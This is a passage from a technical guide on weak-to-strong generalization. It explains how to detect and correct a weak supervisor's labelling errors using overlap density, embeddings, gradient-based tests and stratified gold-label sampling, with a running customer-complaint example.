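Some examples in a slice can help the student label the rest. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, distinguish easy patterns, which the supervisor can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. The message "Fantastic, a third broken kettle, I want a refund" contains both. Supervisor C labels it correctly because it recognises the word "refund", and the student can learn from that label that this kind of sarcasm goes with complaints. The student can then recognise sarcastic complaints that contain no easy pattern.

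Overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both patterns. In this account, the number of overlapping inputs, not the size of the dataset, limits how well the student learns the hard pattern. In a simulation, a student with very few overlapping inputs struggled to learn the hard pattern and sometimes lost accuracy on easy inputs. As overlap density rose, the student improved sharply and approached the accuracy it would have had with gold labels. Shin and colleagues also report that overlap density tracked weak-to-strong generalization in experiments with fine-tuned language models and with labelling functions.

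Nobody knows in advance which inputs overlap, so they propose a way to find them without gold labels:

1. Treat the inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence as containing only the hard pattern.
2. Compare the embedding of every other input with those of the hard ones, using the inner product.
3. Treat the inputs with the highest scores as overlapping.

An algorithm sets both cut-offs by looking for abrupt changes in the sorted scores. A project with several sources of unlabelled data can use the estimated density to decide where to collect more.

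This procedure would miss supervisor C's sarcastic complaints if C is confident about them, since the first step would not mark them as hard. The argument also assumes that the weak labels on hard inputs are noise that the student learns nothing from. That is reasonable if those labels are wrong in both directions, but C's errors all go one way. If 1,000 sarcastic complaints in the pool mention a refund and 9,000 don't, the student trains on nine wrong labels for every correct one. Overlap should help much more if the project first removes the 9,000 mislabeled ones.

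### Which errors the student inherits

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out exactly which errors pass from supervisor to student in the simple case where the student is linear, such as a linear layer on fixed features, and the loss is squared error. Training then finds the function closest to the weak labels among those the student can represent, which is a projection onto a subspace.

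The supervisor's error e splits into a part Pe inside that subspace and a part Qe outside it. Writing A for the student's risk (its average squared error) when it trains on clean labels, the two risks are

$$\text{supervisor} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = A + \|Pe\|^2$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's error that can be predicted from the student's inputs, and none of the error that depends only on things it doesn't see. For example, a crowd may make more mistakes late in the day. If the student never sees the time of labelling, or anything that varies with it, it can't learn that pattern, and with enough data those errors average out.

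In one example, A is 2 and the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the larger component of the error is in a different place in each.

| | Error inside the subspace | Error outside it | Supervisors' average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Case 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

In the first case, training on the weak labels makes the student better than its supervisors, and in the second it makes the student worse. You could not tell the two cases apart from the supervisors' average accuracy.

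### Why unlabelled data can't settle it

If the student could represent the true answer exactly, A would be 0 and the improvement would equal ‖Qe‖², the squared disagreement between student and supervisor, which can be measured without gold labels. But A is usually unknown. Li and Cai show the consequence with a second example, in which u, z and v are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student trained on it predicts 2u + z. The true answer is either ½u + v or its negative.

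If the true answer is ½u + v, the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training the student was a mistake. If it is −½u − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, and the student is the better choice. The inputs, weak labels and student's predictions are identical in both cases, so we can't tell them apart with any amount of unlabelled data. Adding a second supervisor doesn't resolve this in this example either.

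Gold labels can be used to choose between supervisors, and relatively few are needed. For m supervisors and n gold labels, the expected extra risk from choosing imperfect weights on the supervisors is at most v²(m − 1)/n, where v² is a bound on the average squared label at any input. With labels of +1 and −1, v² is 1, so three supervisors and 200 gold labels give a bound of 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on how many features the student uses. It covers only the choice of weights, assumes unlimited unlabelled data, and doesn't help if every supervisor is bad for the student.

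Li and Cai also simulated many supervisors and ranked them by accuracy and by value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. All their experiments are synthetic, so they don't show how often the two rankings differ in practice. Fine-tuning a whole language model isn't linear, so the exact formulas don't apply, though Burns and colleagues' test with shared features suggests the same conclusion.

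### The worst slice for the supervisor may not be the worst for the student

The projection result implies that ranking slices by the supervisor's errors, as slice discovery usually does, can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 1,200 of the 3,000 complaints in one slice and 800 of the 1,000 in another, and the student can't learn to tell the mislabelled complaints from the rest in either slice. A student that settles on the majority label in each slice gets the first slice entirely right and the second entirely wrong. Ranking by errors would put the first slice ahead, but correcting its labels would gain nothing.

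A team can check this by training the student on the uncorrected labels and measuring its errors on held-out gold inputs in each slice. Most slice discovery methods were built for this job. Slices that the student has already repaired need no correction. The comparison requires one extra training run and a few gold labels per slice, and it also shows whether regional correction is worth attempting.

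### Asking the student to rewrite the labels

A strong model can also correct the weak labels before anyone trains on them. In label refinement, the model sees an input with its weak label, or a set of weakly labelled examples, and writes a new label. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can leave errors that no amount of data removes.

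They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of several ways of answering, called latent concepts. The weak examples help the model to work out which concept the task requires. Unless they rule out every other concept, the refined labels remain a mixture:

$$q_{\text{refined}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\,\hat{q}(k \mid x)$$

where q̂(k | x) is the weight that the model gives to concept k after seeing the examples. For customer messages, one concept might count every unhappy customer as complaining, and another might count only explicit demands. If the model ends up with 80 per cent of its weight on the first, it will mislabel about a fifth of sarcastic complaints, however many messages it relabels. Recording its most probable answer would avoid these errors, but only while the right concept has the most weight.

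Training directly on weak labels has the same limitation in this framework. This conclusion is less favourable than that of expansion theory because here both the weak labels and what the student learned in pretraining are biased. An idealised procedure does better by identifying the concepts in the strong model's own output, finding the one closest to the weak data, and training only on examples of that concept. In a small test of teaching GPT-4o mini a persona from weaker models' answers, training on those answers lowered its accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The idealised procedure, which used k-means to separate the concepts, preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. Somerstep and colleagues say it may be impractical for harder tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

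That procedure would probably fail with Supervisor C too. C's labels fit the concept "only explicit demands" almost perfectly, so the concept closest to the weak data would be wrong. A strong model that understood sarcasm would infer that the company doesn't count sarcastic complaints. Adding a few sarcastic complaints with gold labels to the examples would probably correct that impression.

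## Which model's embeddings show the error regions

Slice discovery, cluster matrices and neighbour votes all rely on mislabelled inputs being close together in some embedding. Whether they are depends on the model that produces the embedding. Supervisor C's sarcastic complaints might form a tight cluster in one model's embeddings and sit among thank-you notes in another's. The embeddings can come from five main sources.

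- The supervisor's own hidden states, the vectors it computes while it labels an input. They cost almost nothing extra and may contain signs that the supervisor was unsure.
- The student's embeddings from before any training on weak labels. A stronger model has probably learned distinctions that the supervisor lacks. Its embeddings also indicate which errors it is likely to copy, since those errors have to follow a pattern that it can represent.
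- An independent pretrained encoder, a model that turns text or images into vectors for general use. It played no part in the labelling, so it has no particular reason to share the supervisor's blind spots. It also works when the labels come from a crowd or a paid service.
- Influence embeddings, as in InfEmbed, which can explain the errors in a gold set but can't place pool inputs, because they need the true label.
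- Concept or sparse features, a long list of readable properties, such as "mentions a refund" or "sarcastic tone", with a score for each.

### When right and wrong labels share one region

A supervisor often fails on a group of inputs because it doesn't represent what distinguishes them from other inputs. If C's vectors for a sarcastic complaint and a sincere thank-you note are nearly identical, any clustering or classifier that uses those vectors will treat the two alike, however many gold labels it gets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite a similar argument by Xue and colleagues (2025), who attribute part of the students' shortfall in weak-to-strong generalization to directions that matter for the task but lie outside the supervisor's representation.

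AUC, the usual measure of an error predictor, can hide this problem. Suppose an embedding separates the 1,000 gold messages into plain complaints, sarcastic complaints and everything else, and each message's score is the error rate of its group. The AUC is then 0.98. Another embedding puts the 100 sarcastic complaints in one group with 100 thank-you notes. Its AUC is still high, at 0.92, because the mixed group contains far more errors than the others. But only 47 per cent of the "not a complaint" labels in that group are wrong, so reversing them would introduce more errors than it fixed.

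Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino with several embeddings, changing nothing else. On photographs with simulated predictors, replacing CLIP with BiT, an image model trained without captions, lowered precision-at-10 from 0.57 to about 0.48. Embeddings from a network with random weights still scored about 0.34, probably because Domino also uses the true labels and the predictions.

With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT embeddings tied, each nearly 15 points ahead of the audited classifier's own final-layer activations. This supports the worry about a supervisor's own embeddings, but the gap was much smaller when the planted failure came from a correlation, such as a classifier that recognises birds by the sky behind them. On chest X-rays too, the classifier's own activations did worst on rare and mislabelled subclasses but were competitive on correlations.

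Eyuboglu and colleagues explain the exception by noting that a model probably represents any shortcut it relies on. If a supervisor labels every message containing the word "thanks" as "not a complaint", its hidden states are likely to show which messages contain that word. But if it never learned to notice sarcasm, its hidden states may not show which messages are sarcastic. Supervisor C could be either kind, and we can't tell which from its error rates.

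Encoders trained on the relevant kind of data also did better. For chest X-rays with simulated predictors, replacing the specialised encoder with BiT, a general encoder, lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.70. For recordings of brain activity, an encoder trained on recordings and reports scored 0.70, compared with 0.53 for the activations of a seizure classifier.

All of this concerns only the final layers of image, X-ray and brain-recording classifiers. A language model that labels customer messages has learned far more than that task, so its hidden states could represent sarcasm even if sarcasm doesn't affect its labels.

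### What hidden states add for language models

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the hidden states of a small language model can predict errors well. They compared several ways to extract the hidden state that their trust functions use, on chess puzzles with 50,000 labelled examples. The AUC rose steadily with depth, from 0.77 at layer 1 to 0.93 at layer 13 and 0.96 at layer 28, the last. It also depended heavily on position, with 0.96 at the last word of the answer, 0.74 at the last word of the question, and 0.77 when averaging over the whole answer.

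The difference between question and answer embeddings may be smaller for ordinary labels. A chess move takes several tokens to write, but the model produces a one-word label directly from the hidden state just before it, so that state already contains most of the information in the answer.

If the vectors encode the weak label, clusters will tend to split by it, which causes a problem for estimating a noise matrix for each cluster. In a cluster where every message has the weak label "not a complaint", both rows of the matrix are (0, 1), so the matrix can't correct anything. Trust scores and relabelling still work, because they only need the share of labels that are wrong. Anyone who wants a matrix for each cluster should embed the input without asking for a label.

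Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that a trust function can work as well without the whole vector. They compressed the 1,024 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The AUC was 0.87 with 16 numbers and 0.91 with 64, the same as with all 1,024. Compression might help more in a project with 1,000 gold labels, which has fewer labels than the vector has entries, but they tested it only with 50,000.

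A high AUC does not show that hidden states add anything to information that is easier to obtain. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add for two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the models had to recall the official codes of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The other task used about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

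Their baseline combined the text of the question and answer, the answer's length and format, the model's token probabilities and how consistently it answered when asked repeatedly. They fitted a logistic regression to each type of information and another to the resulting scores. Then they added a score from the hidden state 70 per cent of the way through the model's layers. The table gives the AUC for predicting errors.

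| Task and model | Text and output information | Hidden state alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Codes, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

For the codes, hidden states alone predicted errors very well, but adding them to the other features barely helped. The code itself predicted Qwen's errors with an AUC of 0.983, partly because the same codes could appear in both training and test data. Multiple choice is closer to labelling, since the model picks from a fixed list. There, the hidden state alone slightly beat all the other features combined, and adding it to them raised the AUC by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama. These gains are real but modest. They were larger when Li, Ma and Wang left out the probabilities and repeated answers, although the final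 predictor was then worse.

So hidden states carry information about a language model's errors, but neither study compared them with the embeddings of an independent encoder. The nearest comparison is with public reward models, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues used to choose weak labels on the world-knowledge questions. Students trained on the trust function's choices did better in all eight cases, by 1 to 5 points. But the reward models hadn't learned from gold labels on a similar task, and the trust function had probably seen some of the questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a good encoder with the same gold labels would do as well as the trust function.

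### After a model has fitted the weak labels

The student's embeddings are a good choice only if they come from before or early in its training on the weak labels. A student that has learned to reproduce C's labels has to classify sarcastic complaints the same way as thank-you notes, so its embeddings may lose any earlier separation between the two.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how much is lost. They trained two image networks pretrained on ImageNet, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, for 40 epochs on datasets with wrong labels from human annotators, web searches or random flips. By the end, the networks predicted 99 to 100 per cent of the wrong labels on the noisiest human-labelled sets. The researchers saved copies of each network during training and tested whether various scores could still find the wrong labels, using true labels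 only to evaluate the results. They ran every setting five times.

One of these scores flags an input if the network's prediction differs from the label. Another flags an input if its last-layer features are closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own, which makes its "feature margin" negative. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that each score flagged after 40 epochs, on two datasets where about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

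| Dataset and network | Prediction differs | Negative feature margin | Label-swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, ViT-S | 1 | 7 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10N, ConvNeXt-T | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100N, ViT-S | 0 | 3 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100N, ConvNeXt-T | 0 | 4 | 31 |

After two epochs, the same two scores had estimated the share of wrong labels to within 3 points on these human-labelled sets. Fitting also made the features misleading. After 40 epochs, the nearest other class in feature space was the true class for at most 8 per cent of the wrongly labelled images. Neighbour votes also became less reliable. On CIFAR-10N with ViT-S, where 39 per cent of the labels were wrong, the share of images whose neighbours mostly had another label fell from 45 per cent after two epochs to 9 per cent after 40.

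The label-swap test in the last column is Li, Fan and colleagues' own method, and it uses gradients. Let g_i(y) be the gradient of the loss on input i with label y, taken over parameters in the last four blocks of the network. They discard its signs and its overall size:

$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\|g_i(y)\|_1}$$

The result shows where training on this example would change the network, regardless of how much. They average q over all inputs with the same observed label c to get μ_c, and measure how well an input fits a label by

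$$m_i(y) = \cos\big(q_i(y), \mu_y\big) - \max_{c \ne y} \cos\big(q_i(y), \mu_c\big)$$

The test then relabels the input as the closest other class and flags the original label if the fit improves. Unlike an influence embedding of an error, the test doesn't need the true label, so it works on a pool of inputs whose true labels are unknown.

The signal remains after the network fits a wrong label because a gradient combines the network's activations for the input with an error signal from the label. Fitting the wrong label shrinks the error signal, so the loss looks normal, but leaves much of the error signal's pattern intact. A cat labeled "dog" still has the activations of a cat and the error pattern of a dog, so it matches neither class until the label changes. On CIFAR-10N, the label-swap score had an AUC of 0.965 after 40 epochs, compared with 0.757 for the loss. Without the division by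 overall size, the score's AUC fell to 0.784.

The choice of layers also mattered. Across 11 image settings, the same test with only the classifier's final features and outputs had an AUC of 0.957 after two epochs but 0.654 at the end of training. At the end of training, the AUC was 0.932 with the last block and 0.958 with the last four blocks. So if a project only has the finished student, its final layer is the worst of these three choices for finding errors. An early checkpoint is better than the finished student. On CIFAR-10N, the plain loss after two epochs had an AUC of 0.980, higher than the label-swap test on the finished network.

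The results for text were much weaker. Across nine settings with RoBERTa, DeBERTa and a Qwen3 model, the label-swap score averaged 0.723, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the other scores that use only the final model. TracIn, an influence method that adds up signals from checkpoints saved during training, reached 0.760.

None of these tests used labels from a weak model, and the method could fail on supervisor C. Few sarcastic complaints have the right label, so the average for "complaint" comes mostly from plain ones. The test would find C's errors only if the network's activations for sarcastic complaints are closer to those for plain complaints than to those for thank-you notes. Li, Fan and colleagues also left out methods that compare labels among neighbours in a separate pretrained encoder, because these need different inputs, but such methods are the obvious alternative for someone with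 a pool to correct.

### Concepts and sparse features

Concept features can expose a distinction that a network has blurred. Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on several tasks, including adding two handwritten digits. Using labels for the individual digits, it found a group of images in which the network misclassified the right-hand 3 as a 2. They infer that some ways of writing 3 overlap with 2 in the learned representation. In the same experiments, plain k-means had a precision-at-10 between 0.05 and 0.21 on four datasets, while CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.00. These results suggest that plain clusters may not match rare slices, though CB-SLICE has the large advantage of concept labels.

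Sparse features don't need such labels. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses them to find text on which one language model does better than another, and argues that such features need not divide the data into separate groups. For example, a message can be sarcastic, concern a kettle and mention a refund. K-means has to put it in one cluster, perhaps the one for kettles, but a regression on sparse features can link the errors to sarcasm across all products. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) also tries sparse features for finding slices. But a sparse autoencoder only rewrites what the model already represents, so if the supervisor can't recognise sarcasm, its features won't include it.

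### Testing embeddings on half the gold set

No source of embeddings is best in every case, so a project team should compare the candidates on its own gold set. The comparison doesn't require training the student and takes five steps.

1. Split the gold set into halves, and keep near-duplicates or messages from the same customer in the same half. Li, Ma and Wang did this with answers to the same prompt.
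2. Compute each embedding for the gold inputs and compress them all to the same length, such as 64 numbers. The pool can supply the directions for the compression, because that step needs no labels.
3. On one half, fit a logistic regression that predicts the error indicator from the embedding. Fit another to cheap information such as the weak label, message length, word counts and the supervisor's confidence, and a third to both together.
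4. On the other half, compute the AUC of each predictor. Also compute neighbour agreement: for every mislabelled input, find its ten nearest inputs in the fitting half and record the share that the supervisor also mislabelled.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results.

Only features that exist for pool inputs belong in this test, which rules out influence embeddings.

Neighbour agreement shows a problem that AUC does not. About 81 per cent of a mislabelled message's neighbours are also mislabelled in the embedding that separates C's sarcastic complaints, compared with about 41 per cent in the embedding that mixes them with thank-you notes. Both figures are well above the 10 per cent expected by chance, but in the mixed embedding most of a mislabelled message's neighbours have correct labels. Neighbour agreement matters more for relabelling by region, while AUC is more relevant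 if the plan is only to drop the most doubtful labels.

A simple predictor is usually the right choice for a gold set of this size. On the multiple-choice questions, Li, Ma and Wang got an AUC of 0.829 from Qwen's hidden states with logistic regression and 0.783 with a small neural network. They also fixed the layer in advance. Reporting the best of all 28 layers would make hidden states look better than they are, so any search should choose the layer by cross-validation within the fitting half.

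Small differences in AUC between embeddings mean little. With 1,000 gold messages and a 10 per cent error rate, each half contains about 50 errors, so an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.035. Comparing two embeddings on the same messages reduces the uncertainty in their difference. Li, Ma and Wang estimated this uncertainty by resampling the test inputs thousands of times and recomputing both AUCs on each sample. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the embedding that takes less compute is the sensible choice. This will often be the general encoder, because it works for any supervisor.

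## How many gold labels regional correction needs, and where to collect them

The clusters themselves cost no gold labels, because embedding and grouping the inputs needs none. Estimating a noise matrix inside each cluster does. A matrix for K classes has K(K−1) unknown entries, so C clusters have

$$C \times K \times (K-1)$$

unknown entries between them. With 20 clusters, that is 40 numbers for two classes, 1,800 for ten and 198,000 for a hundred. In practice the problem is a little easier, because each gold label gives information about a whole row. A gold set of 1,000 labels has 25 labels per row on average with two classes, five with ten classes, and one for every two rows with a hundred.

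### What 100 random labels reveal about a bad cluster

If a team draws 100 gold labels at random in the two-cluster example, about 20 fall in cluster B and about 14 of these belong to class 1, where the supervisor's miss rate is 80 per cent. The standard error of the estimated miss rate is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{14}} \approx 0.11$$

When the true miss rate is 80 per cent, correction magnifies an 11-point error in its estimate. Let a and b be the probabilities that class 1 and class 0 inputs get the label 1. Since the share of 1-labels in B is 0.155, forward correction estimates the class 1 share as (0.155 − b)/(a − b), which is the true 0.70 when a is 0.20 and b is 0.05. If the gold sample gives an estimate of 0.30 for a, the estimated share falls to 0.42, and the student learns that most of B belongs to class 0. If the sample gives 0.10 for a, the formula gives 2.1, which is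 impossible for a share.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of such a corrected share. Let s be the share of 1-labels among n weak labels, p the true class 1 share, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of gold labels in the two classes. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(a-b)^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0}\right]$$

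The divisor a − b is 0.90 in cluster A and 0.15 in cluster B, so the same uncertainty inside the brackets counts 36 times as much in B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns about small values of this divisor, which medical statisticians call Youden's J.

For B, with 20 gold labels, the formula gives the matrix estimate a standard error of 0.53. The formula is a poor approximation when the error is this large, but the estimate is clearly useless. Ignoring the weak labels and counting how many of the 20 gold inputs belong to class 1 gives a standard error of 0.10. In A the matrix does better, with a standard error of 0.03 against 0.06 for counting. The matrix therefore needs fewer gold labels than counting where the supervisor is good, and more where it is bad.

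Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a language-model judge is better than a direct human count. If the judge is equally accurate on both classes, it must be at least 85 per cent accurate, even in the most favourable case, where the share being estimated is one half. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

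Relabelling B needs fewer gold labels than estimating its matrix, because it only requires knowing whether more than half of B's 0-labels are wrong. In fact, 66 per cent are. About 17 of the 100 gold labels fall on B's 0-labels, and going with the majority of those 17 gives the right answer about 92 per cent of the time. So 100 random gold labels are too few for forward correction in B, but probably enough to decide whether to reverse its 0-labels.

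### When to shrink or merge clusters

A cluster's own estimate suffers from sampling error, and the global estimate suffers from being an average over other clusters. Let r be the cluster's true miss rate, d its distance from the global rate, and n the number of gold inputs in the cluster that belong to the class. The cluster's own estimate has an expected squared error of r(1 − r)/n, while the global rate has a squared error of d², if it is itself known precisely. The best mixture of the two is the shrinkage formula for cluster matrices, with the weight on the global rate set to

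$$m = \frac{r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

gold labels. The cluster's own estimate beats the global rate when n is larger than m.

B's miss rate of 0.80 is far from the global 0.244, so m is about 0.5, and one or two gold labels from B estimate its miss rate better than the global rate does. For a cluster with a miss rate of 0.30 in a dataset with a global rate of 0.25, m is 84. An estimate from 14 labels in that cluster would typically be off by 12 points, while the global rate is off by only 5, so the global rate is the better choice.

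Using one m for all clusters therefore pulls the worst ones too far towards the average, especially when labels are scarce. With m at 20 and only 14 class 1 labels in B, the inferred class 1 share drops to about 0.22. A single m works well when the clusters differ by similar amounts. When a few clusters are very bad and the rest are alike, merging the similar ones and keeping separate matrices only for the bad ones works better. The team should use one half of the gold set to choose which clusters to merge and the other half to estimate the rates, because with many clusters some will look bad by chance.

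Splitting the data too finely can make an estimate less accurate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) simulated different ways of choosing which items people should label, using datasets where every item already had a human label. One of them, HelpSteer3, has 2,017 pairs of chatbot answers in four task groups. When they divided each group into ten bins by an AI judge's score, they had to spread 100 labels across 40 bins, and 30 of the bins got only two labels each. Five bins per group gave a more accurate estimate.

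Very small counts can also produce estimates of exactly zero. B contributes about six class 0 inputs to a sample of 100, and the supervisor has a 74 per cent chance of labelling all six correctly. The estimated false-alarm rate would then be 0, and the student would treat a 1-label in B as proof that the input belongs to class 1. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with a weak prior that adds half a success and half a failure to every count, which turns 0 out of 6 into 0.07. For K classes, the prior adds 1/K to each cell of a row.

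With many classes, there are far fewer numbers to estimate if each cluster has its own overall error rate but takes its pattern of confusions from the global matrix. Twenty clusters and ten classes then need 110 numbers instead of 1,800. However, this method can't represent clusters where the supervisor confuses different classes than it does globally, which Thapaliya and colleagues found in language-model labels.

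### Neyman's rule

A random gold set gives each cluster labels in proportion to its size. The statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule for stratified samples, which draw separately from each group, is to give more labels to groups that are larger or more variable. If w_k is a cluster's share of the pool and r_k its error rate, the cluster's share of the gold labels should be proportional to

$$w_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

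The square root is the standard deviation of the error indicator, which is 0.22 for A and 0.49 for B, where 57.5 per cent of the weak labels are wrong. Multiplying by the cluster sizes gives 0.174 for A and 0.099 for B, so B should get about 36 per cent of the gold labels instead of 20 per cent.

This allocation is optimal for estimating the supervisor's overall error rate. With 100 labels, a simple random sample has a standard error of 3.6 points. Taking 80 labels from A and 20 from B lowers it to 2.9, and Neyman's allocation lowers it to 2.7. Most of the gain comes from dividing the sample by cluster rather than from moving labels into B.

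Estimating B's matrix takes many more labels from B. Reducing the standard error of the miss rate in B to 0.05 requires 64 class 1 inputs, so about 91 gold labels from B. Random sampling would need more than 450 labels in total to include that many. A team that wants the matrix and has a budget of 100 labels should therefore collect nearly all of them from B, since a few labels from A are enough to show that the supervisor does well there.

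Using Neyman's rule also requires knowing the error rates before collecting the labels. A common substitute is the supervisor's own confidence. Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 question-answering systems, estimating how often the evidence each system cited supported its answer. Allocating labels by the automatic rater's confidence lowered the mean-squared error of the estimates for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5 per cent, but raised it by 71.7 per cent for another.

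In the worst case, the rater gave the highest-scoring group of answers scores close to 1, so the rule treated those scores as almost certain and cut the group's quota from 25 labels to 5. But people judged only 77 per cent of those answers to be supported. Similarly, if supervisor C is confident that sarcastic complaints are not complaints, the rule would send few labels to the region with most of the errors.

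When Liu and colleagues softened the rater's probabilities, for instance from 0.80 to 0.67, the error fell in 20 of 27 settings, while sharpening them raised it in 26. A team that has only confidence scores should probably stay close to proportional allocation until it has some gold labels.

### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Often a project wants to know an average, such as the true share of complaints, and not the label of each message. Prediction-powered inference estimates it from many automatic ratings f(x) and a few human ones y. It averages the automatic ratings over the pool of N inputs, then uses the n gold inputs to measure and remove the rater's bias:

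$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \lambda f(x_i)\big)$$

The number λ sets how much the automatic ratings count. With λ at 0, the formula is the ordinary average of the gold labels. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, however biased the rater is, so a bad rater only makes the estimate less precise.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, 2024) apply the formula separately in each stratum (a group fixed in advance), with its own λ, and average the results, weighted by stratum size. The best λ in a stratum is roughly the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f. They prove that, in large samples and with labels allocated in proportion to stratum size, the stratified estimate of an average is never less precise than the unstratified one.

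For the two-cluster pool, whose true class 1 share is 54 per cent, the formulas give the following standard errors with 100 gold labels.

| Method | λ | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 0 | 5.0 |
| One correction for the whole pool | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| A correction in each cluster | 0.90 in A, 0.24 in B | 2.8 |
| The same, with 34 of the 100 labels in B | 0.90 in A, 0.24 in B | 2.6 |

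The stratified version makes good use of the weak labels in A and gives those in B almost no weight. These figures are for a known λ, and estimating it from a few labels per stratum adds some error.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on ratings of summaries (the Seahorse dataset), question answering with cited evidence, and galaxy shapes. They divided each dataset into ten strata by the automatic rater's score. Compared with using human labels alone, the unstratified method narrowed the confidence interval by about 10, 20 and 25 per cent on the three datasets, and the stratified method narrowed it by up to about 20, 30 and 35 per cent. On Seahorse, 300 human labels with the stratified method gave an interval as narrow as 600 human labels alone. The guarantee that the intervals contain the true value holds only for large samples, so it gives little assurance when a stratum has only two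 or three labels.

A simpler design may achieve most of the gain. In the two-cluster example, a team could form four groups from the cluster and the weak label, draw gold labels from each group in proportion to its size, and weight each group's average by its size. The standard error is again 2.8 points, and there is no λ to estimate. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found on real data that after dividing the items into ten bins by score, even the best possible linear correction lowered the mean-squared error by only another 1.0 to 5.3 per cent.

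The method does not change any training labels. It can show that 70 per cent of the inputs in B belong to class 1 when the weak labels suggest 15.5 per cent, but not which ones. It is still useful for regional correction because relabelling in B requires this class share.

### Corrections that hide real effects

Removing bias with a small gold set adds noise. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects research conclusions. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as deciding whether a party manifesto leans left or right. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the models' labels and once with human labels.

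Combining a few human labels with uncorrected model labels produced significant results for 30 to 38 per cent of the differences that were not significant in the human data. Two correction methods, which use a random or deliberately chosen human sample to remove the models' bias, sharply reduced this false positive rate. One of them reached the nominal 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

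Both results occur because uncorrected labels make a dataset look large and precise, so real and spurious differences both appear significant. Correction widens the intervals to reflect how few labels people have checked, and many real differences are then no longer significant. With 1,000 human labels, Baumann and colleagues got the best balance of the two errors by discarding the models' labels. Lee and colleagues similarly found that a mediocre judge can be worse than none.

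The human labels also contained errors, although Baumann and colleagues removed items on which annotators disagreed. "Real" here means significant in the full human dataset, which doesn't always match the truth. The study also doesn't test training, where a student may learn from corrected labels even if they are too noisy for a significance test. Still, it suggests that a team with 100 gold labels shouldn't expect correction to come without drawbacks, even when it removes the bias completely.

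Baumann and colleagues found little difference between three ways of choosing items for human labelling: choosing at random, choosing items on which the model reported low confidence, and choosing items that a trained predictor predicted the model would get wrong. They did not try choosing by cluster.

### Collecting labels in rounds

A team that doesn't know the error rates in advance can learn them as it goes. A simple way to do this when relabelling in a two-class task has four steps.

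1. Divide each cluster by weak label and draw a few random inputs from every group.
2. Estimate the share of wrong labels in each group, with a confidence interval.
3. Collect the next batch from groups whose interval includes 50 per cent, starting with the largest, because the right correction there is still unclear.
4. Stop in a group once its interval lies entirely on one side of 50 per cent, and stop altogether when the remaining groups are too small to matter.

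In the two-cluster example, B's 0-labels need about 33 gold labels before a 95 per cent interval for their error rate excludes one half. A's 0-labels need very few, because if half of them were wrong, the chance that six random ones would all be right is 1 in 64. Checking the interval after every batch makes it more likely that the search will end early by chance, so the threshold for stopping should be stricter than 95 per cent.

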